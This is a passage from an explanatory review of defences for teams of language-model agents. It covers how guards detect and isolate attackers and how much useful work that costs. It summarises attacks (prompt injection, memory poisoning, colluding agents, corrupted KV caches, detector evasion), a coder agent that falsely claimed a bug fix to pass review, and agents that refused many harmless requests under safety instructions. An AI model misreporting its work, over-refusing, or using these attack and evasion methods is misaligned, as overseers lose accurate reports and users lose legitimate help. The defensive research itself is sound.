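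Cutting the wrong agents' links can also make attacks succeed more often. Under memory attacks on CSQA in the random layout, DOMINANT's AUC was 38%, and cutting its suspects raised the ASR from 24.00% to 34.33%. BlindGuard lowered it to 8.67% in the same test. DOMINANT was presumably cutting off honest agents that would have corrected the false answer and leaving the attackers connected.

### How much one missed attacker costs

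Miao and colleagues also limited the defences to two cuts in teams with three attackers, so at least one attacker always kept its links. In the star, the undefended ASR was 39.00%. On what appear to be the same MMLU questions, G-Safeguard lowered it to 17.33% with three cuts but only to 27.00% with two, so leaving one attacker connected undid nearly half of the benefit.

A missed attacker does more harm when the other agents are more susceptible to attack. With the small model Qwen3-8B under prompt injection in a random layout, the attack success rate (ASR) was 75.3% without a defense, 46.0% with BlindGuard and 21.0% with G-Safeguard. Miao and colleagues report that BlindGuard distinguished attackers from honest agents about as well with Qwen3-8B as with GPT-4o-mini. Its ASR with GPT-4o-mini was lower, at 30.00%, because those agents were less affected by the malicious content that got through.

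In larger teams under memory attack, BlindGuard reduced the attack success rate from 29.51% to 5.57% with 20 agents and from 20.92% to 3.76% with 50. It slightly increased the average time for three rounds of discussion, from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes.

Miao and colleagues also tested two ways to evade the detector. In one, attackers imitated the reasoning behind the right answer while arguing for the wrong one. The ASR was between 20.67% and 27.67%, close to BlindGuard's results against ordinary prompt injection. In the other, an attack agent wrote irrelevant text to draw suspicion away from its partners. In the star topology, this gave an ASR of 35.7% without a defence, 20.0% with G-Safeguard and 17.3% with BlindGuard. Both attacks are fairly simple, and the attackers don't test their messages against the detector before sending them.

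### Guards on teams without an attacker

Every result so far comes from teams under attack. Wang and colleagues report no run of G-Safeguard on a team without attackers, so their experiments don't measure how much useful work is lost to its false alarms. Miao and colleagues tested both defences on teams without attackers, using GPT-4o-mini and two sets of CSQA questions. Without a defence, the teams answered 90.0% of the first set and 100% of the second correctly. With G-Safeguard, they got 88.3% to 91.7% of the first set right and 98.3% to 100% of the second. With BlindGuard, they got 88.3% to 90.0% of the first set right and 100% of the second.

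These percentages are consistent with sets of 60 questions, so neither guard changed the result by more than one question in any layout. If BlindGuard kept to its usual rule of flagging three agents, it cut off three honest agents in every run with almost no effect on the team's results. However, each agent had the whole question and could answer it alone, and the silenced agents presumably still voted, so the test would not detect the loss of work that only a silenced agent could do.

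### Cutting single links and whole communities

A defender can also judge the links separately. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network to follow the conversation over time and compute two scores. Node risk entropy measures the risk at each agent, and edge attack conductivity measures how readily each link would carry an attack. TopoSHIELD then removes the riskiest links and isolates compromised groups of closely connected agents.

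The five-agent tree shows what the change of unit does. Agent 2 is again the attack agent.

| What the defender cuts | One-way links removed | Honest agents that still read agent 2 | Honest agents still in contact without going through agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's outgoing links | 3 of 8 | None | 1 and 3 |
| All of agent 2's links | 6 of 8 | None | 1 and 3 |
| Only the link 2→1 | 1 of 8 | 4 and 5 | 1 and 3 |
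| Both links between agents 1 and 2, isolating the community 2, 4 and 5 | 2 of 8 | 4 and 5 | 1 and 3 |

Cutting the single link 2→1 protects agents 1 and 3 with little loss of useful work, since agent 2 can still read what agent 1 writes. Agents 4 and 5 lose nothing if agent 2 is honest, but they remain exposed if it is an attacker. Isolating the community also leaves them with the attacker, and it stops them from getting a second opinion from agent 1 through agent 2. Isolating the community can make sense when agents 4 and 5 are already infected, or when the defender must protect the other agents quickly and has no time to work out which ones are compromised.

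Cutting a single link achieves less in densely linked teams. If all five agents can message each other, a false claim from agent 2 can still reach agent 1 through agents 3, 4 or 5 after the link 2→1 is removed. Blocking every route from agent 2 to agent 1 takes at least four cuts, and cutting agent 2's four outgoing links does this while also protecting the rest of the team. Link scores are therefore most useful in sparsely linked teams, or when a link is dangerous because of what its particular receiver can do, such as send money.

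Huang and colleagues report that TopoSHIELD reduced toxicity by 58% on GPT-4o while keeping a success rate above 90%. Toxicity is a different measure from the share of agents giving wrong answers, so the 58% can't be ranked against G-Safeguard's figures. If it is a relative reduction, a toxicity score of 0.50 would fall to 0.21. The success rate measures useful work, which most ASR results don't, but interpreting it requires knowing the same teams' success rate before the cuts. A fall from 99% to 91% would mean nine times as many failed tasks, but the change would be trivial if the rate had started at 92%.

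### Cutting off agents that work together

Attackers can also coordinate to mislead a team. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this. In false consensus, attackers endorse each other's claims so that a wrong answer seems to have wide support. In targeted suppression, they repeatedly attack one honest agent's credibility. In group exclusion, they back each other and reject whatever anyone outside their group proposes. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the team as a whole chose the wrong answer on 43.80% of questions under group exclusion and 46.40% under false consensus, compared with 31.60% under the stronger of two attacks in which the same number of attackers acted separately.

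GroupGuard looks for these patterns by having an auditor agent label each message as supporting another agent, questioning it or just giving information. For false consensus, it finds groups whose members support each other and gives each group the score

suspicion = α · loyalty + (1 − α) · aggression

Loyalty is the average strength of members' support for one another, aggression is the average strength of their attacks on outsiders, and α is 0.5. For group exclusion, GroupGuard replaces aggression with the share of outsiders that the group has questioned.

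For example, suppose agents A and B in a team of five endorse each other and question agent E, all at full strength (1), but leave C and D alone. Their loyalty is 1. They made two of their six possible attacks on the three outsiders, so their aggression is 0.33 and their suspicion is 0.67. They would get the same score if they were honest, had the right answer and were trying to correct E.

GroupGuard therefore tests suspects before cutting them off. It gives them multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as how to respond when a colleague criticises their schedule, with answers that range from cooperative to hostile. An optimiser picks questions that best separate known attackers from known honest agents in a simulation:

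value of question *q* = average hostility score of attackers on *q* − average hostility score of honest agents on *q*

Under false consensus, this second step raised detection accuracy from 63.40% to 83.20%. But it works only if attackers' answers reflect how they actually behave. An attacker that recognises the test could pick the cooperative answer every time, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may learn to imitate honest behaviour.

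Once an agent fails the test, GroupGuard permanently removes its outgoing links. This leaves every link between honest agents in place. Tao and colleagues write that the removal keeps the honest agents connected, but as the tree shows, the remaining links may not be enough to connect them.

The main tests used teams of five with two attackers. They covered three models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B) and five sets of questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and programming. The agents had different roles. On programming tasks, for example, an architect proposed a design, others improved, reviewed and tested it, and a decision maker wrote the final code. These teams came closer to dividing up a job than the quiz teams in the other tests, although every agent could still see the whole problem.

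Pruning restored much of the lost performance. Under false consensus, the average accuracy of the DeepSeek-V3.1 teams rose to 94.20%, which Tao and colleagues describe as close to the level before the attack. They also report results for larger teams:

| Attack | 10 agents, no defence | 10 agents, GroupGuard | 20 agents, no defence | 20 agents, GroupGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False consensus | 57.50% | 84.20% | 52.70% | 83.20% |
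| Targeted suppression | 59.70% | 86.70% | 54.50% | 85.40% |
| Group exclusion | 58.90% | 89.20% | 57.70% | 88.00% |

The three results for 20 agents with GroupGuard match, to the second decimal, its detection accuracies for five-agent DeepSeek-V3.1 teams under the same attacks, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The table may show how often GroupGuard classified agents correctly rather than how often the team solved its task, or someone may have copied the wrong column. The 94.20% for five-agent teams is therefore the clearer evidence of recovery.

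Tao and colleagues also report precision, the share of flagged agents that really were attackers, and recall, the share of attackers that GroupGuard flagged. Precision ranged from 71.2% to 90.1%, which they consider high enough to avoid frequent mistakes about honest agents. In the worst case, targeted suppression on programming tasks, precision was 71.2% and recall 74.5%. In a team with two attackers and three honest agents, that works out as follows:

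attackers flagged = 2 × 0.745 = 1.49

all agents flagged = 1.49 / 0.712 ≈ 2.09

honest agents flagged ≈ 0.60 of 3, or 20%

The same calculation gives false-positive rates of 7% to 16% for the other attacks and question sets. If those rates hold for each run and the errors are independent, a team with three honest agents would permanently lose at least one honest agent's contribution in roughly 20% to 40% of runs.

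## How isolation reduces useful work

If GroupGuard silences an honest agent in 20% to 40% of runs, the loss of useful work depends on what that agent was contributing. It may have had one vote among many, the only copy of a document, a job that no other agent could do, or a correction to another agent's mistake. Cutting off a real attacker can also reduce useful work, because the attacker's job still needs to be done.

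To measure the loss, researchers can run the same team on tasks without any attack, once with the defence and once without it. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing attacks and defences on teams of agents, define the cost of a defence this way:

ΔBTCR = benign task completion rate without the defence − benign task completion rate with it

Two of the tested defences, a monitor and a guardian agent, lowered a compromised agent's attack success by 60 points on coding tasks but gave no measurable protection against colluding agents. A team that used them against collusion would still lose any useful work they prevent in clean runs.

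### Fewer votes

Suppose nine agents answer a question independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, and the team takes a majority vote. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all wrong answers agree. Without an attack, the vote is right when at least five of the nine agents are right:

P(vote is right) = Σ<sub>*k*=5…9</sub> C(9, *k*) · 0.7<sup>*k*</sup> · 0.3<sup>9−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.901

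Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of nine. Suppose two of the nine are attackers that always vote for the wrong answer. A correct result still needs five right answers, but only the other seven agents can supply them. The table shows what happens when a guard removes two agents from the vote.

| Situation | Agents still voting | Honest agents that must be right | Chance that the vote is right |
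|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no guard | 9 honest | 5 of 9 | 90.1% |
| No attack, guard removes two honest agents | 7 honest | 4 of 7 | 87.4% |
| Two attackers, no guard | 7 honest, 2 attackers | 5 of 7 | 64.7% |
| Two attackers, guard removes both | 7 honest | 4 of 7 | 87.4% |
| Two attackers, guard removes one attacker and one honest agent | 6 honest, 1 attacker | 4 of 6 | 74.4% |
| Two attackers, guard removes two honest agents | 5 honest, 2 attackers | 4 of 5 | 52.8% |

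Even a perfect guard doesn't bring the team back to 90.1%, because seven votes are less reliable than nine. A guard that removes one attacker and one honest agent still helps, but one that removes two honest agents does about 12 points worse than no guard, since the attackers then hold two of seven votes instead of two of nine. Removing two agents at random would give 62.2% on average, slightly below the 64.7% with no guard.

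Whether the guard is worth having depends on how often attacks happen. Assume that it removes two honest agents in every clean run and exactly the two attackers in every attacked run. It then costs 2.7 points in each clean run and gains 22.7 points in each attacked one. If *q* is the share of runs under attack, the guard pays when

*q* × 22.7 > (1 − *q*) × 2.7, or *q* > 2.7 / (2.7 + 22.7) ≈ 0.11

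The guard raises average accuracy only if attackers are present in more than about 11% of runs. If it removed one attacker and one honest agent each time, the threshold would rise to 22%. If it still removed both attackers, but removed two honest agents in half of the clean runs and none in the other half, the threshold would fall to about 6%.

False alarms reduce accuracy more in small teams. If each agent is independently correct 70% of the time, removing two agents lowers the accuracy of a majority vote by 2.7 percentage points in a team of nine, 5.3 in a team of five, and 8.4 in a team of three.

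These figures depend on the agents making independent mistakes, which is unlikely when they all run on the same model. In the extreme case, the seven honest agents always agree, so two attackers can never outvote them, and neither the attackers nor the guard changes the team's accuracy of 70%. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a study of which messages a team can do without, found that accuracy on MMLU exam questions rose markedly between three and five agents but only slightly between five and nine. In the voting example, going from five to nine agents adds more than six points. Shared mistakes may explain much of the difference, and they make losing votes less harmful to accuracy than the table suggests.

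The calculation also leaves out discussion. Attackers that persuade honest agents do more damage than their two wrong votes alone, so removing them early gains more than 22.7 points, and isolation breaks even at a lower share of attacked runs. But the guard has to remove their votes as well as their messages. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard still count flagged agents' answers, so they would leave the vote in this example at 64.7% even if they detected the attackers perfectly.

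### Evidence that only one agent holds

When an agent is isolated, the others can make up for its lost vote, but not for a document that only it has seen. In the contract example, suppose agent 2 really holds a signed amendment that the other four agents don't have. The right answer is then 90 days, and only agent 2 gives it. A detector that compares agents with each other can't distinguish agent 2 from the attack agent in the original example. If the guard isolates agent 2, the other four agree on 30 days, which is wrong.

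Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, point out that an honest specialist may stand out because it has seen something the others have not. They tested teams on HiddenBench, a set of 65 questions, and divided the evidence for each question among about four specialists. Every specialist got the shared facts, and each remaining fact went to only one specialist. A coordinator then answered the question from what the specialists sent.

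In the main design, each specialist sent the coordinator a short statement and its KV cache, the intermediate results that a language model stores as it reads. Sending the cache gave the coordinator much more of the specialist's evidence than a short statement could hold, but used about 279 megabytes per question. It also allowed a specialist to send a harmless statement with a corrupted cache, which nobody can check by reading.

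Brito and Baquero reran every question with every possible subset of the specialists to see how much the answers depended on particular ones. When the specialists shared caches, the full team got 21 questions right, but for 10 of those, removing a particular specialist made the answer wrong. When they shared only text, the same was true of 7 of the 16 right answers. Nearly half of the team's right answers therefore depended on one agent staying connected, which can't happen in a quiz where every agent has the whole question. These counts include only losses, and removing a specialist can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

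### A filter and a quarantine compared

Brito and Baquero also tried two ways of excluding bad specialists. The first was a text filter, in which a verifier read each specialist's statement and, if it looked unreliable, discarded that specialist's whole contribution, including the cache. For each question, one specialist argued for a false answer.

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious contributions | 33 | 32 |
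| Honest contributions | 89 | 99 |

The filter rejected 51% of the malicious contributions and 47% of the honest ones, so it did little better than chance. Under attack, exact-match accuracy, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, fell from 0.231 without the filter to 0.200 with it. The same team scored 0.323 without an attack. In separate runs without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy from 0.338 to 0.308 and raised the estimated response time from 2.4 to 4.5 seconds.

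Each of these drops amounts to two questions out of 65, which could be chance. Discarding nearly half of the honest contributions probably lowered accuracy so little because the model, the small Qwen3-4B, was already poor at these questions and the team had little to lose. Specialists answering alone scored 0.202, and a model with all the evidence in a single prompt scored only 0.277.

The second defence was a quarantine against two cruder attacks. These left the statement unchanged and corrupted part of one specialist's cache, either by replacing it with random values or by multiplying it by eight. Both reduced accuracy to zero. The quarantine compared the size of the numbers in each cache and rejected at most one specialist, and only if its numbers measured more than 1.25 times the median of its peers. It caught the corrupted specialist on all 65 questions under both attacks and rejected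 none of the 253 uncorrupted caches in clean runs. With the quarantine, accuracy recovered to 0.338 under the random-value attack and 0.385 under the multiplication attack.

Both quarantined teams scored slightly above the complete team's 0.323, so losing a specialist did not visibly lower the score on this test. The attacker corrupted the same specialist in both attacks, so the quarantined teams were left with the same evidence and should have scored the same. The three-question gap between them is probably noise, and it is larger than the two-question drop from the text filter.

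A much larger test gives a clearer price for a correct removal. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one article, the quarantine again caught every corrupted specialist and reported no false positives:

| Model | No attack | After quarantine, random attack | After quarantine, multiplied by eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.448 | 0.433 | 0.439 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.523 | 0.497 | 0.500 |

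Quarantining one specialist, along with its evidence, lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.6 points. That loss is small compared with an attack that reduces accuracy to zero, but this version of HotPotQA mixes the articles needed for an answer with irrelevant ones, so the quarantined specialist may often have held nothing useful.

The quarantine's perfect record also depended on the attack. When an attacker with access to the coordinator's weights kept the numbers at a normal size and optimised them to mislead, the quarantine rejected none of the 65 malicious specialists and accuracy fell from 0.323 to 0.077. The quarantine therefore did better than the text filter largely because it faced an easier attack. It only had to detect numbers of an unusual size, while the filter had to distinguish a lie from an honest report of evidence that no other agent had seen. With two corrupted specialists, a limit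 of one rejection also leaves an attacker in place, while raising the limit to two discards about half of the evidence.

### Jobs that no other agent does

When a guard removes two of nine honest voters, the team's accuracy falls by 2.7 points. In a pipeline of nine different jobs, where each agent works on the previous agent's output, removing any one agent without replacing it reduces the completion rate to zero.

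This changes the break-even calculation. In attacked runs, isolation turns a bad output into no output, so it can never raise the share of finished tasks. It pays only if a bad output is worse than none. Suppose a finished task is worth 1, an unfinished one 0, and a harmful output costs *H*. Suppose also that without a guard every clean run finishes and every attacked run does harm. If attackers are present in 1% of runs and the guard stops all of those runs along with 10% of the clean ones, it pays when

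0.01 × *H* > 0.99 × 0.10 × 1, or *H* > 9.9

A harmful output would have to do about ten times as much harm as a finished task does good. That could easily be true for a team that makes payments, but it is less plausible for a team that drafts text for a person to check.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues on six systems suggest that isolating a faulty agent could lower a team's task accuracy more than leaving it in place. They generally made the agent that does the core work faulty, such as the coder or the solver. One of the systems, Self-collaboration, has an analyst, a coder and a tester. It solved 76.2% of a set of programming problems when all three worked normally, and 43.3% after the researchers rewrote the coder's instructions to make it introduce subtle errors. They did not try removing the coder, but the team would solve nothing without one unless another agent took over the programming.

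Isolating an agent that hands out work is a harder problem because the rest of the team depends on it for instructions. Yet a defender has the most reason to cut off such an agent when it is faulty, because faults in these agents led to lower scores in tests by Huang and colleagues. MetaGPT scored 22.0 on programming problems when its product manager was faulty and 26.8 when its engineer was. Camel, a system of two agents, scored 25.3 when the agent that gives instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent that carries them out was.

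### Links that carry corrections

Huang and colleagues tested how much performance systems lose to a faulty agent. Flat systems, in which agents talk back and forth as equals, lost 10.5%, less than half the loss in linear systems. Two-way links probably helped, since a reviewing agent that finds a mistake can send the work back.

Links can also do harm. In *NetSafe*, Yu and colleagues found that a single attacker misled a highly connected team. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result because the tasks were different. The *NetSafe* agents were all answering the same question, so each extra link exposed an honest agent to the false claim once more. Huang and colleagues' teams wrote code or solved problems in stages, and a second agent could often see for itself that something was wrong. An agent that notices an error can use the link it arrived on to ask for a fix.

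G-Safeguard cuts only a flagged agent's outgoing links. A flagged coder still receives the tester's bug report and may fix the bug, but the tester never gets the repaired program unless the guard restores the link.

Huang and colleagues measured how much such exchanges can help. They gave every agent in the Self-collaboration team a standing instruction to challenge the work it received. With the faulty coder still in place, the share of solved problems rose from 43.3% to 70.7%. Adding an inspector that read and corrected every message raised it to 75.0%, close to the 76.2% the team scored without a fault. When there was no fault, the two measures together barely changed the score, which was 76.8%. All of these gains required the other agents to keep reading the faulty agent's work.

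An obvious error can even improve the final result. In one case, two agents were writing a function for Fibonacci numbers, and researchers inserted an error next to a mistake already in the code. The second agent noticed only the inserted error and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both. A guard that isolated an agent at its first visible mistake would have prevented this second look at the code. In a GPT-3.5 debate system, deliberately inserted errors raised performance at judging texts by up to 12.1%.

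But honest agents don't always catch errors. In another case, a reviewer reported a bug in a specific line. The coder left the line unchanged but added a comment saying it had fixed the bug, and the reviewer approved the program. This trick worked on all six systems. They ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and current models may be harder to fool this way. Still, a link to another agent helps correct errors only if that agent checks the work itself.

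### Suspicion without any cuts

A defence can reduce cooperation without cutting any links between agents. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles. After the team had started work, an attacker told one agent to set off a reaction that would blow up the laboratory, and the researchers watched whether the instruction spread.

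The four defences changed the agents' instructions or memories and left every agent and link in place. Two added safety instructions to every agent's standing instructions. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to work against the spread. The other two were "vaccines", false memories in which the agent had already received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the passive vaccine the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also warned its colleagues. The remembered requests were unrelated to explosions. One asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to a stranger's address.

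In a second experiment, Peigné and colleagues sent harmless but unusual requests to agents that already had a history of seven messages, and counted how many the agents followed. The figures are averages over five OpenAI models from 2024:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless unusual requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
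| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Agents given safety instructions turned down many harmless requests from other agents. The effect on the team resembles that of a cut link, because the sender does not get what it asked for. With the active instructions, one version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but it followed only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo caused more explosions and followed fewer harmless requests.

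By this measure, the vaccines did not reduce cooperation, and the active one gave the best protection on average. The "tax" in the title therefore applies to the instructions, not the vaccines. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that following odd requests is only a rough stand-in for working well together, and they did not measure how much of the laboratory's research got done.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) later used the term more broadly, for any loss of efficiency or task performance caused by stronger coordination controls and monitoring. Peigné and colleagues tested neither isolation nor outside monitoring, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how much those defences reduce useful work.

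### Links that cost little to lose

Many messages between agents add nothing to the result. Zhang and colleagues connected four GPT-3.5 agents in two dense layouts and deleted links at random. Removing 10% to 30% of the links raised accuracy on MMLU by up to 2.83%. In a team like this, a guard that cut a few links by mistake would do little harm and might even help.

Zhang and colleagues built a tool called AgentPrune to find the unnecessary links and save money, since every message adds to the text that a model has to process. AgentPrune gives each link an adjustable weight and tries out different layouts on five or ten practice questions. A link with a high weight is more likely to appear in a trial. The weights then change so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

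expected score of the sampled layouts − complexity of the table of weights

The first term raises the weights of links that appear in successful trials. The second favours simple patterns of links, which Zhang and colleagues expect to be less vulnerable to noise and attacks. After the practice questions, AgentPrune deletes the lowest-weight links in a single pass.

They added it to two existing systems, AutoGen and GPTSwarm, each with five GPT-4 agents:

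| System and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, MMLU | 82.13% | 82.78% | $7.54 | $6.09 |
| AutoGen, HumanEval (programming) | 85.41% | 86.65% | $8.83 | $7.34 |
| AutoGen, GSM8K | 90.06% | 92.85% | $73.21 | $59.60 |
| GPTSwarm, MMLU | 83.98% | 83.05% | $47.60 | $23.05 |
| GPTSwarm, HumanEval | 84.49% | 84.96% | $57.49 | $29.80 |
| GPTSwarm, GSM8K | 89.74% | 90.58% | $234.76 | $57.17 |

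With AgentPrune, accuracy fell in only one of the six cases, and by less than a point. Pruning also made one fully connected team more resistant to an attacker. When one agent was instructed to lie, that team scored 78.4% on MMLU without AgentPrune and 83.9% with it.

This is good evidence that dense teams have links they don't need, but a security guard chooses its cuts differently from AgentPrune. AgentPrune tests links on practice questions and keeps the ones that help, while a guard cuts the links of whichever agent looks suspicious, however useful they are. In one team that AgentPrune pruned for MMLU, the knowledge expert kept many outgoing links and the critic kept many incoming ones. A false alarm about the knowledge expert would have removed links that AgentPrune had found useful. In another version of the team, the psychologist lost all of its outgoing links, so a false alarm about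 the psychologist would have had almost no effect on that team's work.

The result also doesn't extend to pipelines. Zhang and colleagues write that AgentPrune needs more than three agents and that a chain is too simple for it. Every link in a one-way chain carries all the work done so far, so no link is redundant.

### Why interchangeable agents hide the cost

Isolating every agent loses little useful work if a single agent can do almost as well as the team. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MMLU, one GPT-4 agent scored 82.14% and a fully connected team of five scored 83.15%, so even a defence that cut every link could lose only about one point, provided one agent was left to answer. The possible loss is larger on the programming test, where one agent scored 71.68% and the team scored 83.75%. Across four kinds of task, Huang and colleagues found that teams beat single agents by about five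 points on average. These small margins help explain why G-Safeguard and BlindGuard appeared to do so little harm in the clean-run tests by Miao and colleagues.

Agents with different roles can still have the same abilities. A "doctor" and an "economist" that run on the same model have the same knowledge, so either can answer the other's questions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the role descriptions, no score on any of their six tests fell by as much as two points. Huang and colleagues also note that agents sharing a model can do part of one another's work. A test team with five job titles may therefore recover from losing a member far more easily than a team whose members have separate documents, tools or permissions. If only one agent has the password to a customer database, the others can't take over its job.

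The attack success rate doesn't show this loss, because it counts harmful outputs but not missing ones. A software team whose coder has been cut off can get the best possible score, 0%, because it produces no code at all. To measure the loss, a test would have to give each agent something that the task requires and the other agents lack, then count finished tasks in both clean and attacked runs. HiddenBench meets the first condition, but the model that Brito and Baquero mainly used answered only about a third of the questions correctly even with every specialist connected.

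## Tracing what a faulty message reached and stopping only that

Cutting off an agent stops its next message, but other agents may already be working from its earlier ones. In the contract example, silencing agent 2 after round 1 would not have protected agent 4. Cutting off more agents or links would have protected it, but some honest agents' work would have been lost. A defender who knew which messages each agent had read could stop only the affected work and let the rest continue.

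*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to trace where a faulty output went and block only the actions that depend on it. The system starts from an alarm about the output and does not work out which agents are dishonest.

### A wrong schedule in a smart home

The main example in the paper is a smart-home service with three agents. A planner writes a device schedule once, at startup. An assistant reads the schedule and handles a user request about every two seconds, and 30% of the requests make it switch a desk lamp on or off. The assistant keeps the conversation in memory, so after it reads a wrong entry in the schedule, all its later replies may depend on that entry. An automation agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule.

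Suppose the alarm comes 15 seconds after the assistant starts work. In a typical undefended run, 15 of the service's 81 tasks already depend on the bad entry, and seven wrong lamp commands have gone out. Another 13 follow, the first of them 7.6 seconds after the alarm. Silencing the planner can't stop these, because the planner has already done its part. Zhan and colleagues compared several responses, with five runs each:

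| Response to the late alarm | Wrong lamp commands after the alarm | Answers based on the bad schedule | Correct answers | Healthy automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Block the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| G-Safeguard's rule | 11 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
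| Airlock, selective cut | 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 10 |

Airlock has two settings. Full quarantine pauses the assistant, which here has the same result as stopping the whole team. The selective cut removes only the assistant's permission to operate the lamp, so it keeps answering users from a bad schedule. Zhan and colleagues classed replies to users as outputs that need no protection, but many users would probably prefer no answer to a wrong one.

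When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest response, blocking the planner's output, did best. It worked in all five runs and kept all 45 answers correct. Each of Airlock's settings blocked the read in only one run of five, for an average of nine correct answers. In a simulation, Zhan and colleagues set the selective cut to assign no value to answers based on bad data, and it then blocked the read in all 120 runs.

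### Recording who read what

Airlock runs on EdgeCitadel, a platform for agents spread over several computers and phones, which Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi (2026) introduced earlier in *EdgeCitadel*. In the version Airlock uses, each computer runs a supervising program, and agents can send messages, share files or operate devices only through it. They never hold the device passwords. The supervising program logs each of these actions in order, and a central coordinator combines all the computers' logs into a provenance graph.

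The provenance graph shows what actually influenced what, while the communication graph shows who is allowed to write to whom. The points in the provenance graph are tasks and their outputs, and an arrow from *u* to *v* means that *u* influenced *v*. Data arrows record that a task read a message or file. Session arrows link successive tasks that share a conversation or memory. Authority arrows record which task started which, but Airlock does not use them to trace bad data.

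Let *X*<sub>0</sub> be the outputs or tasks that the alarm names. Airlock marks *v* as tainted, meaning exposed to bad data, under this rule:

*v* is tainted if *v* is in *X*<sub>0</sub>, or if there is an arrow *u* → *v* such that *u* is tainted and *t*<sub>taint</sub>(*u*) ≤ *t*<sub>use</sub>(*u* → *v*)

Here *t*<sub>taint</sub>(*u*) is the time *u* became tainted, and *t*<sub>use</sub>(*u* → *v*) is the time *v* used it. If the assistant reads the bad schedule at 12:05, an agent that read the assistant's notes at 12:00 stays clean, while one that reads them at 12:10 becomes tainted. An agent can declare which of its inputs it used. If it doesn't, Airlock treats every input the agent received as used.

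Full quarantine follows directly from this rule and needs no further calculation. Airlock pauses each tainted task that is still running, withdraws its permission to act on the outside world, and holds every tainted output and pending action. This also stops tainted agents from doing harmless work.

### The cheapest cut between bad data and protected actions

The selective cut looks for a less disruptive way to keep bad data from reaching actions that matter. It uses a second graph containing only work still in progress, waiting messages and actions, and the next steps each agent has permission to take. On one side is *s*, which stands for all tainted work. On the other is *t*, which stands for all protected actions, such as device commands. Airlock has a set *A* of switches that remove links between the two, for example by pausing a task, holding one message, or withdrawing one permission.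 It chooses the set of switches *C* that solves this problem:

minimise Σ<sub>*a* ∈ *C*</sub> *c*(*a*) over all *C* ⊆ *A*, such that no path from *s* to *t* remains after removing the links in *R̂*(*a*) for every *a* in *C*

*c*(*a*) estimates how much healthy work switch *a* would disrupt, and *R̂*(*a*) is the set of links the switch can remove in time. To get *c*(*a*), add up the healthy tasks that the switch would halt, 0.5 for each healthy task that would lose a permission, and the requests that a long-running service would probably receive later. Tainted work adds nothing, and a fixed 0.01 per switch discourages unnecessary ones. In the smart home, withdrawing the lamp permission has a lower *c*(*a*) than pausing the assistant because users will keep asking the assistant questions.

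These estimates were poor predictors of the work lost. Across 172 runs with a cut, their correlation with the lost computing work was only 0.13, partly because most runs lost nothing. A common mistake was to assume that disabling an idle agent would lose little work, even though it had tasks coming up. Basing the estimates on agents' expected future work raised the correlation to 0.7, but Zhan and colleagues checked this only afterwards, on recorded runs. A bad estimate makes a cut more wasteful but not less safe, because every allowed solution has to block all the paths.

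Finding the cut that loses the least useful work can be very slow in general, because one switch may remove many links and switches may overlap in complicated ways. Airlock's switches are usually nested. For example, pausing a task blocks everything that withdrawing its permissions would block, and more. When they are nested, the problem reduces to a standard one called maximum flow, which a computer can solve quickly. This took about 0.03 milliseconds in the tests.

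### Switches that would arrive too late

A cheap switch is useless if the lamp command goes out first. Airlock therefore counts a link as removable only if the switch should take effect before the link's deadline *d*(*e*), the earliest time at which a message or action could go through:

*R̂*(*a*) = { links *e* in *R*(*a*) : *t*<sub>now</sub> + β + *L* < *d*(*e*) }

*R*(*a*) contains every link that the switch would remove if it had enough time. The planning allowance β is 50 milliseconds, and *L*, the expected delay at the computer that applies the switch, is normally 400 milliseconds.

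One of the proofs by Zhan and colleagues uses a small example with costs of 1, 10 and 100. Suppose, for illustration, that a tainted agent is about to unlock a door 0.3 seconds from now and turn on a lamp and a heater two seconds from now. Switch A covers all three actions at a cost of 1, but takes 0.45 seconds. Switch B covers only the door and the lamp at a cost of 10, and takes 0.15 seconds. The defender can also hold any single action in 0.15 seconds, at a cost of 100.

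| Switches | Stopped in time | Still goes through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lamp, heater | Door | 1 |
| B | Lamp, door | Heater | 10 |
| A and B | All three | Nothing | 11 |
| A and a hold on the door | All three | Nothing | 101 |
| Three separate holds | All three | Nothing | 300 |

The best choice is A and B together, for 11. A solver that ignored deadlines would pick A alone, and the door would open.

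Zhan and colleagues tested whether deadlines help by adding delays of up to four seconds to Airlock's commands. The normal version never let a tainted action through after the alarm, but a version that ignored deadlines did in one of 12 runs at the longest delay. This agrees with the theory, but one run is little evidence of how often deadlines matter in practice.

### Hold broadly, confirm, then release

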